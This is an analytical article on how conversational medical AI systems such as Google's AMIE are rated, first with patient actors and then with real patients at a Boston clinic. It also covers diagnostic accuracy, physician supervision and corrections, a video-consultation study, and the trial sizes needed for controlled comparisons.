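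For each conversation, the researchers should record what the user told the model, what the model advised, and what the user decided. They could then check whether the score on each dimension predicts the step it should affect. A model that scores high on history-taking should obtain more of the important facts from users, and users of a model that scores high on clarity should act on correct advice more often.

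The judge model should score the human conversations as well as the simulated ones, as one did in Schmidgall and colleagues' study. If only its scores for the human conversations predict people's decisions, the problem is the simulated patient. If neither set of scores predicts them, the problem is the judge or the rubric.

Acted scenarios would be enough for a first version, because the right answer is known. A second version could recruit people with their own symptoms, as Breda and colleagues did, and find out weeks later what care they sought and what their doctors concluded. This would take longer and give messier outcomes, but it would show what people do when the decision affects their own health.

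## What happens when the same rating forms are used with actors and then with patients?

The ratings stay high, at least for the one system that researchers have tested with both actors and clinic patients, but the patients' ratings are harder to interpret. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research system that interviews patients by text chat, outscored primary care doctors when patient actors and specialists filled in the forms. Patients at a Boston clinic later gave it mostly good marks on the same forms. But nobody rated the clinic's doctors on those forms, Google had rebuilt AMIE since the tests with actors, and a physician watched every chat and talked to the patient before the patient rated AMIE.

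### AMIE with patient actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports the actor study, which used a format based on the OSCE. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each scenario, they consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, in random order. Neither the actors nor the specialists who read the transcripts knew which consultations were AMIE's.

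AMIE diagnosed the cases more accurately than the doctors. The specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 items, and the actors on 25 of 26.

Those counts make the advantage look broader than it probably was. Many items rate similar qualities, such as listening and putting the patient at ease, so a halo effect could put AMIE ahead on a dozen of them at once. The doctors were also working in an unfamiliar medium, since few of them normally diagnose people by typing. AMIE ran on a version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, in that study, so the scores are out of date.

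Google has since repeated the exercise with harder tasks. Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended AMIE to care over several visits. AMIE performed at least as well as physicians, according to Nature Asia's press release on that work, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In another simulation, AMIE took the history but left all the advice to a supervising doctor. It prepared cases for that doctor better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors did.

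### Three forms and the people who fill them in

The actor and clinic studies use the same three forms. Patients, or the actors playing them, complete one form in full and parts of the other two. Physicians who read the transcript complete the rest.

| Form | Origin | What the patient or actor rates | What the physicians rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire (GMCPQ) | The UK medical regulator's form for patients to give feedback on their doctor | Everything, including explanation, honesty, confidentiality and willingness to return | Nothing |
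| Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES) | A UK examination for hospital physicians | How the doctor handled their concerns and welfare | The same, plus history-taking and explanation |
| Patient-Centered Communication Best Practices (PCCBP) | Research on communication between doctors and patients | How well the doctor built a relationship | The quality of communication |

Actors and patients can judge different things when they answer the same item. An actor playing the bus driver knows from the script that he has black stools, so if AMIE never asks about bleeding, the actor can give it a low score for assessing his condition. A real patient in the bus driver's position wouldn't know that AMIE had missed a question, and may well give it full marks because it was polite and listened to him talk about being tired.

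The physicians also have a less reliable record to check the transcript against when the patient is real. An actor's scenario lists what there was to find, but a real patient's medical chart may be incomplete, and the patient may not have told anyone some of what is missing.

### From actors to a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Participants had booked an urgent care visit for a single complaint, and the clinic's triage staff had decided they didn't need emergency care. The team excluded patients known to be pregnant. It also excluded mental health complaints, because no one had validated AMIE for them in simulation. Participants needed a computer, since the study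 didn't allow phones, and English had to be their main language.

The bus driver could easily have qualified. He would have told the triage staff he was tired, and they would have had no reason to send him to hospital.

Up to five days before the appointment, each patient chatted with AMIE while a physician, unseen, watched the patient's screen over a video call. AMIE asked about the complaint, then asked more questions to test its working list of diagnoses. It summarized what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The supervising physician then talked to the patient to clear up worries and correct errors, and the patient filled in the forms after that conversation. The clinic's doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

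Patients agreed by phone to take part for 140 of the 1,452 urgent care visits booked during the study. Of these patients, 114 started a chat and 100 finished one. Twelve of the 14 who dropped out did so because of technical failures or departures from the protocol.

The other two patients had booked for one reason but wanted to talk about another. One had a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern, so the team had to exclude them partway through. Doctors know this kind of patient well, and two in 114 is enough to matter in a busy clinic. A test with actors includes such a patient only if the scenario's writer thinks of it.

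Two more patients missed their appointments, one because the symptoms had gone and one because she was outside the state on the day of a telehealth visit. That left 98 for the analysis.

### Good marks from patients, better ones from physicians

Three of eight physicians rated each chat, and none rated a chat they had supervised. On every item, they rated most consultations favorable or very favorable, and no item had more than three borderline ratings. The few unfavorable ratings all concerned history taking. AMIE took an inadequate family history in four cases, an inadequate past medical history in two and an inadequate medication history in one.

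| | Actor study | Clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical model | AMIE on PaLM 2 | AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Consultations with AMIE | 159 scenarios | 98 patients |
| Did raters also score doctors' conversations? | Yes | No |
| Physicians' ratings | Higher than the doctors' on 30 of 32 items | Mostly favorable on every item |
| Patients' or actors' ratings | Higher than the doctors' on 25 of 26 items | Mostly favorable on all but two items, though below the physicians' where both rated the same thing |

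The two sets of results agree in direction, but we can't use them to measure any drop in performance from actors to patients, because the actor study's headline counts are relative and the clinic's are absolute. AMIE could have done worse with patients than with actors and still have been rated "favorable" nearly every time, because good marks were so common that the form had little room to record a decline.

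Each physician rating is also the median of three physicians' ratings. If one physician thought that AMIE had missed an important drug and the other two were satisfied, the median would still be favorable. The single unfavorable mark for medication history therefore means that at least two of the three physicians found it inadequate in that chat, and one physician may have had concerns about other chats that the medians don't show.

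Patients gave lower ratings than physicians on the PACES and PCCBP items that both groups scored. This is a little surprising, since the patients had just had a reassuring conversation with a doctor, which might have raised their ratings. Perhaps the physicians were comparing AMIE with the hurried histories they usually read, while the patients were comparing it with talking to someone in person. The difference is also a reason physicians' ratings shouldn't be used in place of patients' experience. In the trial of visit-preparation chatbots by Tan and colleagues, patients' and physicians' ratings of individual conversations weren't significantly correlated.

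Patients chose a neutral answer more often on two GMCPQ items than on the others: whether they trusted AMIE to keep their information confidential, and whether it seemed honest and trustworthy. I would trust an actor's ratings least on these two items because, unlike an actor, a patient has something to lose.

 An actor's medical secrets belong to a made-up person, so nothing follows if they leak.

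On four other GMCPQ items, more than a fifth of patients said that they couldn't rate AMIE or that the item didn't apply. These covered treatment decisions, the treatment plan, confidence in the care and willingness to come back. An actor in a full simulated consultation can answer all four, but in the clinic AMIE was used to prepare people to see a doctor. Ratings of family history also meant something different in the clinic. The physicians judged it acceptable for AMIE to leave out family history in 43 of the 98 chats. Leaving it out makes sense for many minor complaints but would lose marks in an exam that expects a full history.

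### Diagnoses and plans

Three internists read each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's first choice matched it in 55 of 98 cases (56%). The diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 73 cases (75%) and in its list of up to seven in 88 (90%). Very close diagnoses also counted as matches.

These are good results for a system that couldn't examine anyone or read their records, but the diagnoses used to judge AMIE weren't fully independent of it. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the answer rested on the judgment of a doctor who had usually received AMIE's list beforehand. If the list swayed the doctor, AMIE would look more accurate than it was. Accuracy did tend to be higher in these cases, though this could also be because easier complaints are less likely to need a test. Accuracy was still high in the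 46 cases that a test had confirmed, which suggests that the list's influence on doctors doesn't explain most of the result.

The physician raters also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinic's doctors. The team put both into the same format and cut the lists of diagnoses to equal length. The raters guessed the source correctly only 59% of the time. Their ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

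*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) attributes the doctors' advantage to having the patient's record, being able to do an examination, and knowing how the clinic worked. That is plausible, and it makes the rough tie on diagnosis more impressive. But the doctors could also build on AMIE's work, whereas in the comparison with actors, doctors and AMIE each worked alone. The lack of significant differences among 98 cases also doesn't establish that the two are equal. The safety rating applies to AMIE's management plans only as written, because neither the patients nor the doctors saw them.

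In its internal reasoning, AMIE kept a running list of possible diagnoses with probabilities. Its uncertainty fell in much the same way during a chat whether or not the final list was correct, so a doctor reading the summary couldn't treat falling uncertainty as a sign that the list was right.

### No safety stops, but several corrections

The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a chat if someone seemed at risk of harm, if AMIE caused the patient significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. They stopped none of the 100 chats. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 44 stops across all 1,452 urgent care visits in the period.

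The bound is looser for each version of AMIE on its own. After 50 chats, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. The team expected little loss of quality, but each model was used in only about 50 clean chats, so the bound for each is about 3 ÷ 50, or 6%.

Supervisors also had to notice a danger before they would stop a conversation. If AMIE had never asked the bus driver about bleeding, the supervisor would have watched a pleasant conversation about tiredness. An experienced physician might have noticed the missing question, but might also have let the chat continue, knowing that the driver had an appointment within days and that there would be a chance to talk to him afterwards.

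Something like this did happen. The preprint lists three occasions on which a supervisor made a remark to the patient:

- One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have.
- One clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future.

Two of the three concerned urgency, where a mistake can do the most harm, and triage staff had already judged that these patients were not emergencies.

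The count had grown by the time the study appeared in *The Lancet*, which Schaekermann (2026) announced on October 8 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE made something up in one conversation and that clinical information was added to five others.

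The two versions are compatible. The preprint's three remarks are one correction, of the misdated operation, and two additions. The published count seems to include the same correction and three further additions, perhaps from the conversations after the chats. The phrase "as many as six" allows for the possibility that the made-up statement occurred in one of the five chats with additions. Six in 98 is about 6%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Most of these additions were probably minor, but a clinic can better judge how much supervision it would need from the rate of corrections than from the absence of stops.

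The clinic's doctors reported one case of a different kind of harm. They returned 60 surveys, 44 of them for visits where they had read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. They found it helpful in 33 of those 44 cases and "somewhat harmful" in one. According to Hits Radio, AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious. No supervisor had stopped a chat because of distress, so the anxiety either fell below the threshold for stopping or came later. The doctors returned no survey for the other 38 visits, so their views on those are unrecorded.

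### Who was missing from the clinic

The study took place at one academic practice, and the participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Slightly over half of the participants reported high health literacy. The supervisors noticed that older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly and had many medicines and conditions to list. These patients probably have the most to gain from a thorough history, and AMIE has more chances to miss something when the medication list is longer.

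Having a physician present made the study safe enough to run, and the supervisors helped some patients with the technology before the chat began. Because of this supervision, the patients' ratings describe AMIE plus a conversation with a doctor. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed improved after the appointment, but the conversation with the doctor may have contributed, because it took place between the two surveys that showed the change. In the study's *Lancet* version, the team concludes that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without a supervising physician.

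Google's parent company paid for the study, and many of its authors work for Google. These ties make a repeat by an independent team more valuable, but they aren't a reason to reject the results, several of which are unfavorable to AMIE.

### General forms and case-specific ones on video

AMIE's text chat also left out everything a doctor learns by looking and listening. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested a different Google system, AI co-clinician, over live video in May 2026. One model, the Talker, speaks with the patient and processes the video. Another, the Clinical Planner, follows the consultation and sends the Talker instructions on what to ask or examine next. This split lets the system reply quickly while still using slower reasoning.

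The patients were again actors, ten resident physicians in internal medicine. They played each of 20 scenarios with AI co-clinician, the same system without its Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and one of three primary care doctors. A second actor repeated ten of the scenarios with all four, for a total of 120 consultations, 30 with each AI system and 30 with the doctors. The actors saw the same video interface each time.

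Raters used two kinds of form. One, TelePACES, is a version of PACES adapted for video that applies the same general items to every consultation. The other was specific to each case and scored each item from 0 to 2. For a patient with back pain, for example, it required the doctor to ask about fever, chills and injected drugs, which together with back pain can point to a dangerous infection.

The results differed noticeably between the two forms. On TelePACES, AI co-clinician came close to the doctors on important items, including the quality of its diagnoses and management plans, and significantly outperformed GPT-Realtime on all the general items. On the case-specific forms, it matched the doctors on triage, but the doctors did better overall. The system was weaker at physical examination and at reasoning about particular diseases.

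The Boston ratings came from general forms, which didn't list the critical questions for each case. The physicians there may still have noticed when AMIE left one out. For a clinic study, researchers could write case-specific items after the chart review, once they know the diagnosis, but hindsight would make some questions look more obvious than they were.

The video study has its own weaknesses. It included only three doctors, and a different three might have changed the gap. Residents also make unusually capable patients. When asked to raise an arm in a particular way to test a shoulder, they know what the doctor is looking for, whereas the bus driver might lift the wrong arm, out of view of the camera. In August, Palepu (2026) announced in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* that AMIE can now hold video consultations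 too, again in simulated settings.

### Trials with a comparison group

A comparison group would show what happens to similar patients who don't use the system. For example, two of the 100 Boston patients missed their appointments. Their charts showed no resulting harm, but without a group that received ordinary care, it is impossible to tell whether a chat with AMIE makes patients more or less likely to turn up.

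Earlier studies with patients mostly addressed narrower tasks. Brodeur and colleagues cite one in which patients talked to a language model before seeing a specialist, which made the consultations more efficient and improved the perceived coordination of care. Another tested a chatbot called Mo on a health advice line, where a physician had to rate each reply within 15 minutes. Using Mo was feasible and generally safe, but the chatbot was closely supervised, as in the Boston study.

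The randomized trial by Tan and colleagues compared two chatbots with each other, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say larger studies of AMIE with controlled comparisons will follow.

Those studies will have to be much larger. If ordinary care misses an important diagnosis at the first visit in 10% of patients, and a chat with AMIE cuts this to 5%, a trial would need about 435 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate the Boston clinic completed its 100 chats, recruiting all 870 or so patients would take nearly six years, so the trial would need several clinics.
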